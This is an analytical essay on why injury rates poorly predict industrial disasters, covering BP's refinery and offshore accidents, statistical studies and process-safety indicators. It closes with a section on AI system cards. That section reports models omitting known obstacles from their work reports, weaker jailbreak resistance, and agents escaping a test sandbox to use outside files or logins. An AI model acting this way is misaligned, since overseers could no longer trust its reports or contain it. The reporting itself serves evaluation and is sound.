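Counting process injuries separately would help, but less than one might expect. If injuries occur independently and average two a year, a given year has about a one in seven chance of four or more even if the risk has not changed. If the risk doubles, a given year still has about a one in four chance of two or fewer.

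When supervision deteriorates and both risks double, the injury total rises to 200, and a manager who took this as a warning about explosions would be right. But the process risk is the same as when the total was 53, so an injury rate can't be interpreted without knowing why it changed.

The example also overstates how well the injury rate predicts disasters, because it assumes that process hazards cause some minor injuries before they cause a disaster. During earlier startups at Texas City, the liquid in the tower repeatedly rose above the range of its gauge without causing an accident like the one that killed 15 people.

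### Ten years without a disaster

A manager who distrusts injury rates might point instead to the absence of disasters. Suppose a plant has a disaster once every 30 years on average, and the risk is constant. Then

probability of no disaster in *t* years = e^(−*t*/30)

Even a plant dangerous enough to average one disaster every 30 years has about a 72 per cent chance (e^(−1/3)) of getting through a decade without one.

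A plant ten times safer, with a disaster every 300 years on average, has about a 97 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Suppose someone initially thinks a plant is equally likely to be the dangerous kind or the safer kind. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is the safer kind rises only to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.72), or about 57 per cent. The dangerous plant's chance of having no disasters would take about 90 years to fall to 5 per cent, and by then the company would have replaced most of the equipment.

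Disaster risk is easier to measure across many plants. Five plants, each with the 30-year risk, have about a 19 per cent chance of all going ten years without a disaster. For 30 such plants, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Hopkins calls this a "zoom effect", in which an event can be frequent enough to measure across an industry but too rare to measure at one site. He adds that a single disaster does not show that safety at a site is getting worse.

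A clean injury record can still persuade people that a major accident is unlikely. Bruyere, who had worked in oil and gas operations since 1993 and joined the remedial team at Texas City, recalls focusing on going as many days as possible without a lost-time injury. Before the explosion, Bruyere assumed such an accident could never happen at BP.

### When an injury rate would be informative

An injury rate is a useful warning of disaster only if much of its variation comes from causes that also affect process safety, such as maintenance spending or the quality of supervision. This is probably more realistic for differences between companies than for changes at one company over a few years. A badly run company may be worse at nearly everything, but a quick drop in one company's rate may only reflect a campaign to prevent falls and cuts.

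Bonuses tied to the injury rate, like those at Texas City, make the rate less informative because they encourage people to lower it in ways that don't make relief valves more reliable. A real change in the rate is also hard to distinguish from chance when too few injuries are reported.

A rising injury rate may deserve more attention than a falling one. Hardly anyone tries to increase injuries, so a rise that does not come from better reporting may well reflect a deeper problem, such as a shortage of supervisors. A falling rate is much harder to interpret because so many people at a company like BP are trying to lower it.

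## Statistical studies of injury rates and major accidents

People study Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon because they had disasters. To learn how injury rates relate to the risk of disaster, researchers also need to count the sites that had no disaster and find out how many of them had low injury rates.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 sites and 14 of them have a disaster within ten years. These numbers are invented.

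| | Sites | Sites with a disaster | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low injury rate | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| High injury rate | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The sites with low injury rates are three times safer, even though most of the 14 disasters happened at them. Someone who studied only the disasters might wrongly conclude that a low rate is worthless or even a bad sign. If only 400 sites had low rates and 600 had high ones, with the same 14 disasters, the risk would be 2 per cent at the low-rate sites and 1 per cent at the others, so the low-rate sites would be twice as dangerous. Because the disasters are identical in both cases, distinguishing the cases requires data on the sites that had no disaster.

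The famous examples may also be unusual among disasters. Writers on safety have more reason to mention a refinery that exploded after winning a safety award than one that exploded after years of high injury rates, because the first is more surprising and memorable.

### Chemical accidents at 1,086 American sites

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) compared injury rates at American chemical sites with and without major accidents in *Linking OII and RMP data*. They had noticed that safety specialists disagreed about whether good everyday safety helps prevent disasters, and that neither side seemed to have any "factual analysis" to support its view.

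The US Environmental Protection Agency requires sites that store large quantities of certain toxic or flammable substances to report serious chemical accidents. Elliott and colleagues matched these reports, by name and address, with the injury records that OSHA collects. The matched data covered 1,086 sites from 1996 to 2000, including chemical plants, poultry processors, refrigerated warehouses and 35 oil refineries. The table shows average injury rates per 100 full-time workers a year.

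| Type of chemical accident | Sites that had one | Injury rate at those sites | Injury rate at the other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Caused a death, evacuation, sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

The 53 sites in the second row had injury rates 24 per cent lower than the rest, but with so few sites the figure is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from 56 per cent lower to 7 per cent higher. However, a test based on ranks, which is less sensitive to a few extreme sites, only just reached statistical significance.

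The likeliest reason for the difference is the kind of work each site does. A poultry processor has a lot of injuries but usually few dangerous chemicals, while a petrochemical plant is the other way round. To allow for this, the researchers gave each site a hazard score:

hazard score = sum, over all its listed chemicals, of log₂(largest quantity stored ÷ reporting threshold)

A chemical stored at four times its threshold adds 2 to a site's hazard score, and one stored at eight times adds 3. More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds. Sites with higher injury rates tended to have lower hazard scores, with a correlation of −0.44.

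After adjusting for the hazard score, the researchers found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either type of accident (p = 0.14 for accidents with injuries and 0.091 for the others). Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone. That could easily be chance, and part of the pattern arises because workers hurt in chemical accidents also count towards the injury rate. Separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers found a similar pattern, but it was again not significant.

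These results do not rule out a moderate link. OSHA might have surveyed a site in only one of the five years, so the site's injury rate is a rough estimate, which makes any real link harder to detect. The accidents were also much smaller than the one at Texas City, and only about three of the 1,086 sites had a chemical accident that killed anyone.

The unadjusted figures are still useful for judging how OSHA chose its inspections, because inspectors must choose among sites that differ in how hazardous they are. If the most hazardous sites tend to have fewer injuries, an agency that inspects the sites with the highest injury rates will visit many poultry plants and few petrochemical plants. This supports the CSB's criticism of OSHA better than the history of a single refinery can.

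### Leaks on the Norwegian continental shelf

Norway's offshore safety regulator, now called Havtil, publishes an annual survey of risk that covers both injuries and the events that can lead to disasters. Havtil classes personal injuries as events with "no major accident potential", separate from oil and gas leaks and loss of well control.

Serious injuries and indicators of major accident risk have moved in opposite directions. Energy Voice (2017) reported that serious leaks and well control incidents increased in 2016 while serious injuries fell. Oilfield Technology's *RNNP 2014* (2015) reported that in 2014 serious injuries rose slightly and well control incidents rose from 13 to 17, while the risk from leaks was the lowest on record.

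An executive who looked only at injuries would have got the wrong idea about leaks in both years, but two years are weak evidence of how injuries and leaks are related in general. If they were unrelated, they would still move in opposite directions about half the time, and a rise from 13 incidents to 17 could easily happen by chance.

Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors*, compared leak records from 1996 onwards with a large questionnaire survey of offshore workers. They found significant correlations between the number of leaks and measures of safety climate, meaning how workers perceive their employer's handling of safety. Earlier attempts to find the causes of leaks in these data had been inconclusive.

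This correlation gives some support to the argument that different accidents share underlying causes, because a badly managed platform could have both an unhappy workforce and more leaks. It also supports the Baker Panel's decision to survey refinery workers. But it does not show which came first, since people who have seen several leaks may well answer gloomily because of them.

### Deaths in American mines

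The best evidence for the accident triangle comes from mining, but it concerns worker deaths from any cause, not explosions and releases. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether the number of injuries at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next.

The researchers recorded only whether a mine had at least one death in a year, so an explosion that killed several miners counted the same as a fall that killed one. They chose this measure partly to keep a single catastrophe from distorting the results. That is sensible in a study of worker deaths, but it makes the study less relevant to disasters.

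The table gives their odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional injury in one year raises the odds of a death the next year by 10 per cent.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, considered alone | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
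| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing more than first aid, but no lost or restricted days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without an injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of event predicts deaths when considered alone. Much of this association is due to the size of the mine, because a mine with more workers will have more injuries and more deaths even if the risk to each worker is no higher. In the adjusted model, a mine with twice the working hours had about 70 per cent higher odds of a death.

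After the adjustment, the two middle rows of the table add almost nothing, and they contain about 99 per cent of the nonfatal injuries in the study. These are the injuries that dominate a recordable injury rate. (An effect of 1 per cent per injury could add up at a mine with dozens of injuries a year, but the data cannot distinguish it from zero.)

The rarer, more severe injuries remained informative, although they would not have warned of many deaths. Mines that had a death averaged 0.09 permanently disabling injuries the year before, so at least 91 per cent of the fatal years had no such injury before them. Deaths themselves were rare, with 668 fatal years in all, or roughly one for every 300 years that a mine operated. A 37 per cent increase in such small odds still leaves a death very unlikely. (The article says that 86.3 per cent of the years had no death, but its own count implies more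 than 99 per cent.)

Yorio and Moore found a clearer triangle when they measured severity by days lost. Mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that had none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with 16 or fewer had about the same odds as those with none. They chose these groupings after trying several, which makes a neat pattern easier to find. They concluded that whether the triangle appears depends on how researchers classify injuries, and that no fixed ratio exists.

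Their models did not adjust for the type of mine, either. Nearly half the mines produced sand and gravel, and a fifth produced coal. If coal mines have both more injuries and more deaths per hour worked, some of the remaining link could reflect the hazards of coal rather than how well each mine was run. Elliott and colleagues tried to solve this same problem with their hazard score.

Yorio and Moore also suggest that a disciplined effort to reduce minor incidents can help prevent deaths. That may be true, but they tested whether injuries predict deaths, not what happens when a mine tries to lower its injury count. A later paper, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), again concludes that the triangle is valid for individual mines, with significant caveats. It reinterprets the same findings for the mining industry, so it does not independently confirm them.

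### Accidents of the same kind

Events without an injury may have predicted deaths in the mines because about three-quarters of them were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, the same hazard that kills miners. A rock that lands where nobody is standing is a near miss, like the object that falls from a crane in Hale's example.

Linda Bellamy, a safety researcher who works with Dutch accident records, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 after comparing large and small accidents. She found that studying small accidents can help prevent large ones only if both involve the same type of hazard. Personal and process safety are therefore related, since the substances that cause large fires also cause small burns to workers. However, her finding does not support combining burns and falls in one injury rate.

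A more recent Dutch study of major hazards, *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, by Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues, analyses 375 incidents over about 20 years at sites covered by the European Union's rules on major chemical hazards. It examines how people handled the process deviation that preceded each incident. An instrument has to indicate the deviation, and people have to detect it, diagnose it correctly and then respond.

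The two BP disasters involved failures at different steps. The gauge at Texas City never indicated the rising liquid, while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon saw the abnormal pressure and misdiagnosed it. An injury rate gives no information about any of these steps. Like the BP investigations, the study by Manuel and colleagues covered only sites that had incidents, so it cannot show how often people caught the same deviations in time.

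### How much of an injury rate is chance

Even a perfectly relevant measure is of little use if it mostly reflects luck. Suppose a site can expect 10 recordable injuries a year. If injuries happen independently and the risk stays constant, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of exactly *N* injuries = 10^*N* × e^(−10) ÷ *N*!

Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 6 injuries gives

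e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7 + 833.3 + 1,388.9) ≈ 0.13

So even if nothing about its safety changes, the site has about a 13 per cent chance of recording 6 or fewer injuries, which its managers could announce as a drop of at least 40 per cent from the expected level. It also has about a 14 per cent chance of recording 14 or more, which would look like a crisis. An executive with five such sites would see at least one of these chance drops in about half of all years, and would probably credit the site's manager for it.

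Real injuries are likely to vary more than this, because one accident can hurt several people at once.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to the recordable injury rate, often called TRIR, in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. They calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true long-term rate 95 per cent of the time. The table shows these intervals for a company that reports a rate of 1.0.

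| Hours worked | Recordable injuries | 95% confidence interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 5 million | 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 10 million | 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 250 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

A company would need about 300 million hours of work to narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05. Yet many companies report their rates to two decimal places.

Hallowell and colleagues also examined 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. They built the best statistical model they could for each company, then checked how well it predicted injury rates. The models succeeded in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so the researchers described injury rates as 96 to 98 per cent random. They needed at least 100 months of data to get reasonable predictions.

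People should be careful with the 96 to 98 per cent figure. It describes these companies and this way of testing a model, and the part played by chance shrinks as the number of injuries grows. (The article puts the data at 3.26 trillion hours worked, which cannot be right. That would take about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years. A figure in billions would be plausible.)

The drop in BP's company-wide count of recordable injuries between 2000 and 2004 was too large to be due to chance. It was about 19 times the typical random difference between two such counts.

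Transocean's injury rate fell from 0.85 to 0.74 before its executives' 2010 safety bonuses. If its workers worked about 40 million hours a year, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

### Whether injury rates predict workers' deaths

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths at the ten companies. They concluded that deaths "occur for different reasons" and that their result debunks the idea that lowering the injury rate reduces the risk of severe accidents.

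That claim goes further than the evidence allows. If monthly injury rates are almost entirely noise, they will not correlate with deaths even when the two have the same causes. Deaths are even rarer than injuries, and the article does not give the number of deaths or a range for the size of any link. The result is a good reason not to infer fatal risk from a few months of injury figures, but it is weak evidence about what causes deaths.

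This also makes the conflict with the mining study smaller than it looks. Yorio and Moore studied thousands of mines, some far more dangerous than others, while Hallowell and colleagues followed trends at ten companies in one industry. Lasting differences between workplaces can show up in a large sample even if a month-to-month change at any one of them means very little.

### How this fits with the BP investigations

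The Baker Panel based its statement that injury rates were "not predictive" of process safety on data from only five refineries. Elliott and colleagues also found no reliable link across 1,086 sites, which strengthens the panel's warning against taking reassurance from a low injury rate. The studies give less support to the view that a low injury rate is itself a warning sign. The only result pointing that way is that sites with major chemical accidents had lower injury rates, and this probably reflects the type of site.

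A positive link like the one in the mines is compatible with what happened at Texas City. In the hypothetical industry at the start of this section, sites with low injury rates are three times safer, but more than half the disasters still happen at them. The link may also be weaker at refineries, because mining deaths and injuries often come from the same hazards, such as falling rock, while this is less true of refinery explosions and everyday injuries. Bonuses tied to injuries, like those at Texas City, would weaken any link further.

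Elliott and colleagues considered whether good everyday safety is necessary but not sufficient for preventing major accidents. If so, a site with many ordinary injuries would be more likely than average to have a major accident, but a low injury rate would not show that a site was safe. They found only limited support for this, from the handful of sites with very high injury rates. If the idea is right, OSHA had some reason to worry about sites with many injuries, but BP's executives had no reason to be reassured by a refinery's low injury rate.

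The CSB also argued that BP's focus on injuries drew attention away from process safety. Testing this claim would require comparing how managers at many companies spent their time and money, but these studies compared how many people got hurt. The evidence for the claim still comes mainly from BP's bonus plans, contracts and reports.

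## The measures that replaced injury rates, and how well they work

If injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, managers need other measures. In January 2007 the Baker Panel asked BP to develop its own process safety indicators. Two months later the CSB asked the refinery workers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to write an industry-wide standard. The CSB wanted some indicators that companies would report publicly and others for use at individual sites. The accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in 2000 had already prompted British regulators to start work on indicators.

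### A pair of indicators for each safeguard

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the chemical industry wrote a voluntary guide called *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). Managers using it first list what could go wrong at a plant and which safeguards should prevent it. They then choose a lagging indicator and at least one leading indicator for each important safeguard, an approach the HSE calls "dual assurance".

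For the alarms on a distillation tower like the one at Texas City, the lagging indicator could be the number of alarms that fail when operators need them, and the leading indicator could be the share of alarm tests done on schedule. Managers set a tolerance, such as 100 per cent of tests on time, and step in when the figure falls below it. The HSE advises that the management team should set the tolerance, not the person responsible for the tests. That is sensible, since someone who is behind with the tests would be tempted to choose a lenient one.

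The guide also has an answer to a problem BP had, that process safety dropped out of reports as managers merged them on the way to London. In the HSE's traffic-light scheme, a safeguard that is red at one site is red for the whole company, so good results elsewhere can't average it away. (A very large company might then be red nearly all the time, and executives might learn to ignore it.)

The HSE's advice on conflicting indicators is risky. It says that if the leading indicators for a safeguard are poor but the lagging indicator is satisfactory, managers are probably measuring the wrong activity. That may be true, but one would also expect late tests and no failures so far at a plant heading for an accident. At BP's Whiting refinery, people put off correcting a faulty relief system partly because it had always worked when needed.

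### The four tiers

API published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A third edition followed in 2021. The standard sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, from large releases down to checks on safeguards. The table shows how the tiers apply to an imaginary outdoor pipe carrying flammable gas. The thresholds come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), and the descriptions of the lower tiers come from an API presentation (2024).

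| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | The pipe leaks 600 kg of gas within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The pipe leaks 60 kg within an hour |
| 3 | Events that challenged the safeguards but stopped short of Tier 2 | The pipe leaks 5 kg, or an inspector finds its wall thinner than the limit |
| 4 | How well the site maintains its safeguards | The pipe's inspection is overdue |

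An outdoor release of flammable gas counts as Tier 1 if it reaches 500 kg in an hour, and as Tier 2 if it reaches 50 kg. The thresholds are lower indoors and for toxic substances, and the outdoor Tier 1 threshold for the most toxic is 5 kg. A smaller release still counts as Tier 1 if it kills a worker or keeps one off work, leads officials to evacuate the neighbours, or causes a fire with at least $100,000 of direct damage. It counts as Tier 2 if it causes a recordable injury or $2,500 of fire damage.

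Even releases of steam and hot water count if they hurt someone, so the pipe accident that killed two workers at Texas City in September 2004 would have been a Tier 1 event. A fall from a ladder counts only if it is connected with a release. API's definition therefore separates process safety from personal safety fairly cleanly, which no injury rate does.

The most worrying figures at Texas City would mostly have belonged in Tiers 3 and 4. Operators repeatedly filled the tower above the range of its gauge during startups, which would be a Tier 3 event at a refinery that had set a safe limit for the level. The share of action items closed is a Tier 4 indicator. Companies that follow the standard must use both tiers, but they define the indicators themselves and API doesn't collect them. API considers them too specific to each site to compare across the industry.

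### The argument over "leading" and "lagging"

API describes Tier 3 as a leading indicator, though a 5 kg leak is a failure that has already happened. Hopkins had complained about this kind of confusion in 2009, in the *Safety Science* paper that criticised both the Baker Panel and the HSE.

He used alarms as an example. A site can count the tests it does on time, the alarms that fail a test, or the alarms that fail in use. By the HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails a test is a leading indicator, but one of the guide's examples treats it as lagging. Whether a measure counts tests done or tests passed matters more than whether it is called leading or lagging, because a site can test every alarm on schedule and find that many don't work. The Baker Panel's examples covered only whether people had done the checks.

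Hopkins also thought the panel partly misdescribed BP's mistake when it blamed the company for relying on lagging indicators. The problem with days away from work was that they measured personal safety. The panel wanted BP to adopt a lagging indicator that combined fires, explosions, losses of containment and process injuries. Hopkins judged an indicator by whether the events it counts are relevant and frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. John Mogford's internal investigation for BP had reached much the same conclusion in 2005.

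The journal published the paper with replies from academics and practitioners. In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) writes that Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. Woods and Wreathall wanted to move on to more pressing questions, and Zwetsloot was more interested in whether indicators help an organisation to learn. Hopkins pointed out in his response that people were using two different dividing lines. The HSE classifies an indicator as leading or lagging relative to a particular safeguard, while others draw the line at the moment of release.

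Mazri argues that no definition will settle this. Safety specialists borrowed the terms from economics, where a leading indicator anticipates a turning point in a series of figures, but they have never agreed on what the turning point is in safety. Hopkins seems right that a manager can do without the labels, though they have one practical use in reminding people to check a safeguard before they need it.

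### Leaks at American refineries since 2011

API publishes yearly totals of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. The event rates are per 200,000 hours worked, like the recordable injury rate.

| Period | Tier 1 events per year | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events per year | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 127 | 0.0882 | 320 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 93 | 0.0606 | 248 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 88 | 0.0655 | 216 | 0.1605 |

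Nearly all the improvement came before 2020, and the Tier 1 rate has risen slightly since then. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. API reports that its rolling averages have fallen by 33 per cent for Tier 1 and 34 per cent for Tier 2 since 2012. A Hart Energy article about an API safety programme reported a fall of more than 50 per cent for Tier 1 between 2011 and 2020, apparently by comparing 2011 alone with a five-year average.

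The first year of the series, 2011, had by far the highest rates. Only 75 refineries took part that year, compared with 92 in 2025, and in slides for the CSB, API's Keim had marked 2011 as a year for validating the data. The 33 per cent figure also depends on that year, because API's average for 2012 covers only 2011 and 2012. Without 2011, the Tier 1 rate fell by 13 per cent between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, and the Tier 2 rate fell by 21 per cent. If events are independent, a Tier 1 change of that size would occur by chance about one time in 28, while the Tier 2 change is far too large to be due to chance.

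So smaller releases have almost certainly become less common, and large ones probably have too, though by less than the headline figures suggest. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the standard, because the series has no data from before API introduced it.

### How far the lesson spread

Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list in February 2009, before the standard existed (*The impact of the BP baker report*, 2011). Of the 331 respondents who had read at least some of the Baker Panel's report, 81 per cent agreed with its findings and 73 per cent considered it important to the future of safety in the industry. Nearly two-thirds said they had already been well aware of the difference between personal and process safety.

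Yet 77 per cent of these readers believed that the two kinds of safety go together, and 40 per cent chose the strongest option, that one cannot exist without the other. Some link is plausible, since the two may share causes. But anyone who believes the strongest version has good reason to be reassured by a low injury rate, which is the mistake the panel attributed to BP's executives.

The respondents were not typical, since only 384 of 5,106 subscribers replied and all had chosen to join a process safety list. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the report's influence. There is also less evidence that companies acted on the report than that readers agreed with it. Among readers who worked for companies in the industry, 39 per cent said their employer had used at least one of the panel's survey questions.

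The CSB held a hearing on safety indicators in Houston in July 2012. According to the CSB's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012), refineries had made progress, but offshore companies, their trade associations and their regulator had not sufficiently learned the lessons of Texas City. API had not intended its standard for offshore use. (Its 2022 guide refers to an optional annex on drilling and production.)

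After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the offshore regulator made companies report more, but mostly about rare events. Companies across the Gulf of Mexico recorded eight losses of well control in 2008, six in 2009 and four in 2010. The number fell in the year of the disaster, though the government suspended deepwater drilling for part of that year.

The CSB suggested tracking how many safety-critical tasks lacked an up-to-date procedure and how often plans changed during drilling. Both would have been relevant at Macondo, where the crew had no written procedure for the pressure test and the plan for leaving the well changed at least five times in a week without a formal risk assessment. But the investigators chose these indicators knowing what had gone wrong. Britain and Norway already had offshore indicator programmes, and companies there used measures such as the availability of safety-critical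 equipment. *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries* (Whewell, 2012), presented at the hearing, describes the HSE's work with British offshore companies.

*The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (CSB, 2025) reports that the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City by March 2025, and credits the industry with new standards on indicators, trailers and fatigue. The review is good evidence that organisations did most of what the CSB asked, but it doesn't test whether disasters became less likely. When the CSB released the review, its chair, Steve Owens, said that "more still needs to be done" (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Report*, 2025).

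The CSB closed the recommendation on indicators in 2022, but only as an "acceptable alternative". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that API had invited a wide range of people to help write the standard, but the committee included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. In the recommendation that is still open, the CSB asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. Texas City went through all three, and the CSB found that BP did not review the safety effects of its budget and staff cuts.

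### Few events at any one refinery

In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, an average of less than one each. At that rate, an average refinery has about a 43 per cent chance of going a year without one. If its risk doubled, it would still have about a 19 per cent chance. API warns that year-to-year changes are not usually reliable, even for the whole industry. Tier 2 events are more than twice as common, so their counts are more informative, but a refinery that averages two a year still can't learn much from one good year.

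A refinery manager therefore has to rely on Tiers 3 and 4, which provide more data but are hard to compare across companies. Even BP's five American refineries, which were under the same management, counted overdue inspections in different ways.

Like the injury rate, the Tier 1 rate also fails to account for severity, because it counts each event once. An explosion that kills 15 people raises the rate by the same amount as a steam leak that keeps one worker at home for a day. API now requires companies to weight Tier 1 events by severity, but its public summary gives only the unweighted rates.

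A total can also hide different hazards, as an injury rate does. *AFPM/API Advancing Process Safety* (2018) attributes about 20 per cent of process safety events to open-ended lines, which are pipes or valves that open to the air and need a cap or plug. This pattern is useful to find, but a refinery could cap every such line and report perhaps a fifth fewer events without making an overfilled tower any less likely.

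### When pay depends on the figures

The Baker Panel wanted managers' pay to depend partly on process safety indicators. One argument for this is that Texas City's closure rate for action items fell after BP removed closing them from the site's bonus plan. But a bonus also gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the plant, and they can do this with indicators in every tier.

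For Tier 1, someone has to estimate how much gas escaped, and an estimate of 480 kg is more convenient for the company than one of 520 kg. A company can also avoid recording a lost-time injury by bringing a burned worker back on light duties the next day, as managers at ICI once persuaded injured men to stay at work. For Tier 3, people can fail to report what happened. For Tier 4, they can sign for work they haven't done, as the Texas City supervisor did on the form for the unfinished alarm checks. An indicator based on that form would have counted the checks as done.

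There were 2.5 Tier 2 events for every Tier 1 event in both 2011–2015 and 2021–2025. This is mildly reassuring, because the ratio should have risen if companies were widely passing off large releases as smaller ones. But it wouldn't reveal manipulation at a few sites, or releases that companies kept out of Tier 2 by recording them in the unpublished Tier 3.

The HSE's pairs of indicators offer some protection, because alarms that nobody tests will eventually fail in use. But if operators need an alarm only in an emergency, they may discover the failure too late. Paying for work that outside auditors can inspect, such as a repaired gauge, is probably safer than paying for a low count of events that employees report themselves.

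### Whether the new indicators predict disasters

Nobody appears to have shown that the replacement measures predict major accidents. The American Petroleum Institute arranges its tiers of process safety measures as a triangle, modelled on the accident triangle that relates minor accidents to serious ones. Mazri writes that for process safety such a relationship "has never been proven valid". The Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers considers it vital to track process safety measures, but says that neither leading nor lagging ones predict the future.

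Researchers should be able to run a partial test by checking whether refineries with many Tier 2 events in one year have more Tier 1 events in the next, as Yorio and Moore did with injuries and deaths in mines. API has collected reports of 1,539 Tier 1 events since 2011, along with the name of each site, but its public summary combines all the refineries. Another trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, collects the same kind of data and makes its annual report available to the companies that take part, according to AFPM's *Occupational Injury and Illness*. A positive result would show only that Tier 2 events help predict large leaks, most of which are nothing like the Texas City disaster.

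Some warnings are also too unusual to track as a rate. Hopkins gives the example of Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, where equipment became abnormally cold some time before an explosion. Managers should have investigated, but tracking a rate would not have prompted them to, because a single event does not show up as a trend.

The best argument for the new indicators is that a refinery explosion generally begins with a release, so preventing releases helps prevent explosions, while preventing falls does not. That is a good reason to count leaks instead of injuries, even without proof that the count predicts anything. The argument is weaker for drilling, because a crew can lose control of a well that has never leaked.

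## What AI developers and incident databases count

An AI developer can count some failures as easily as a refinery counts minor injuries. It can send a model thousands of requests and record how often the model gives a harmful answer, refuses a harmless request, states something false or complies with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its refusals). It can't count catastrophes this way, so it has to estimate their risk less directly.

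Developers publish both kinds of result in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published at least two system cards in autumn 2026.

### Harmful answers, refusals and false statements

The most basic figure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model handles acceptably. In 2025 Anthropic reported 98.76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73 to 1.24 per cent.

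The rate can also get worse from one model to the next. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 97.84 per cent, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card. This was 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6, so the newer model failed nearly three times as often. Each AI developer writes its own test, whereas OSHA defines a recordable injury for every American employer. Anthropic had changed its test since its earlier cards, adding a category on illegal drugs and splitting or merging others, so scores from different cards are not directly comparable.

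Two system cards from September 2026 summarise these results in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

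A model could get a perfect harmless response rate by refusing everything, so developers also measure how often it refuses harmless requests. Both September cards from Anthropic say that this was rare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its September model, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. The two goals still conflict at times. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. (Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.)

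Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1. That is an improvement if the requests no longer blocked were harmless, but not if some were real attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a count of blocks can't confirm that.

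Anthropic tests for false statements by asking the model factual questions that it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score barely changed. But a user who relied on its answers would come across more errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for false statements using cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice.

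Resistance to jailbreaks got worse in OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits OpenAI with reporting it plainly. The card also has a chapter on "blocker deception". In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

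### Agents that go out of bounds

Developers also test whether an agent stays within the limits they set. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. It gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox, according to Help Net Security.

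| Model | Share of tasks in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
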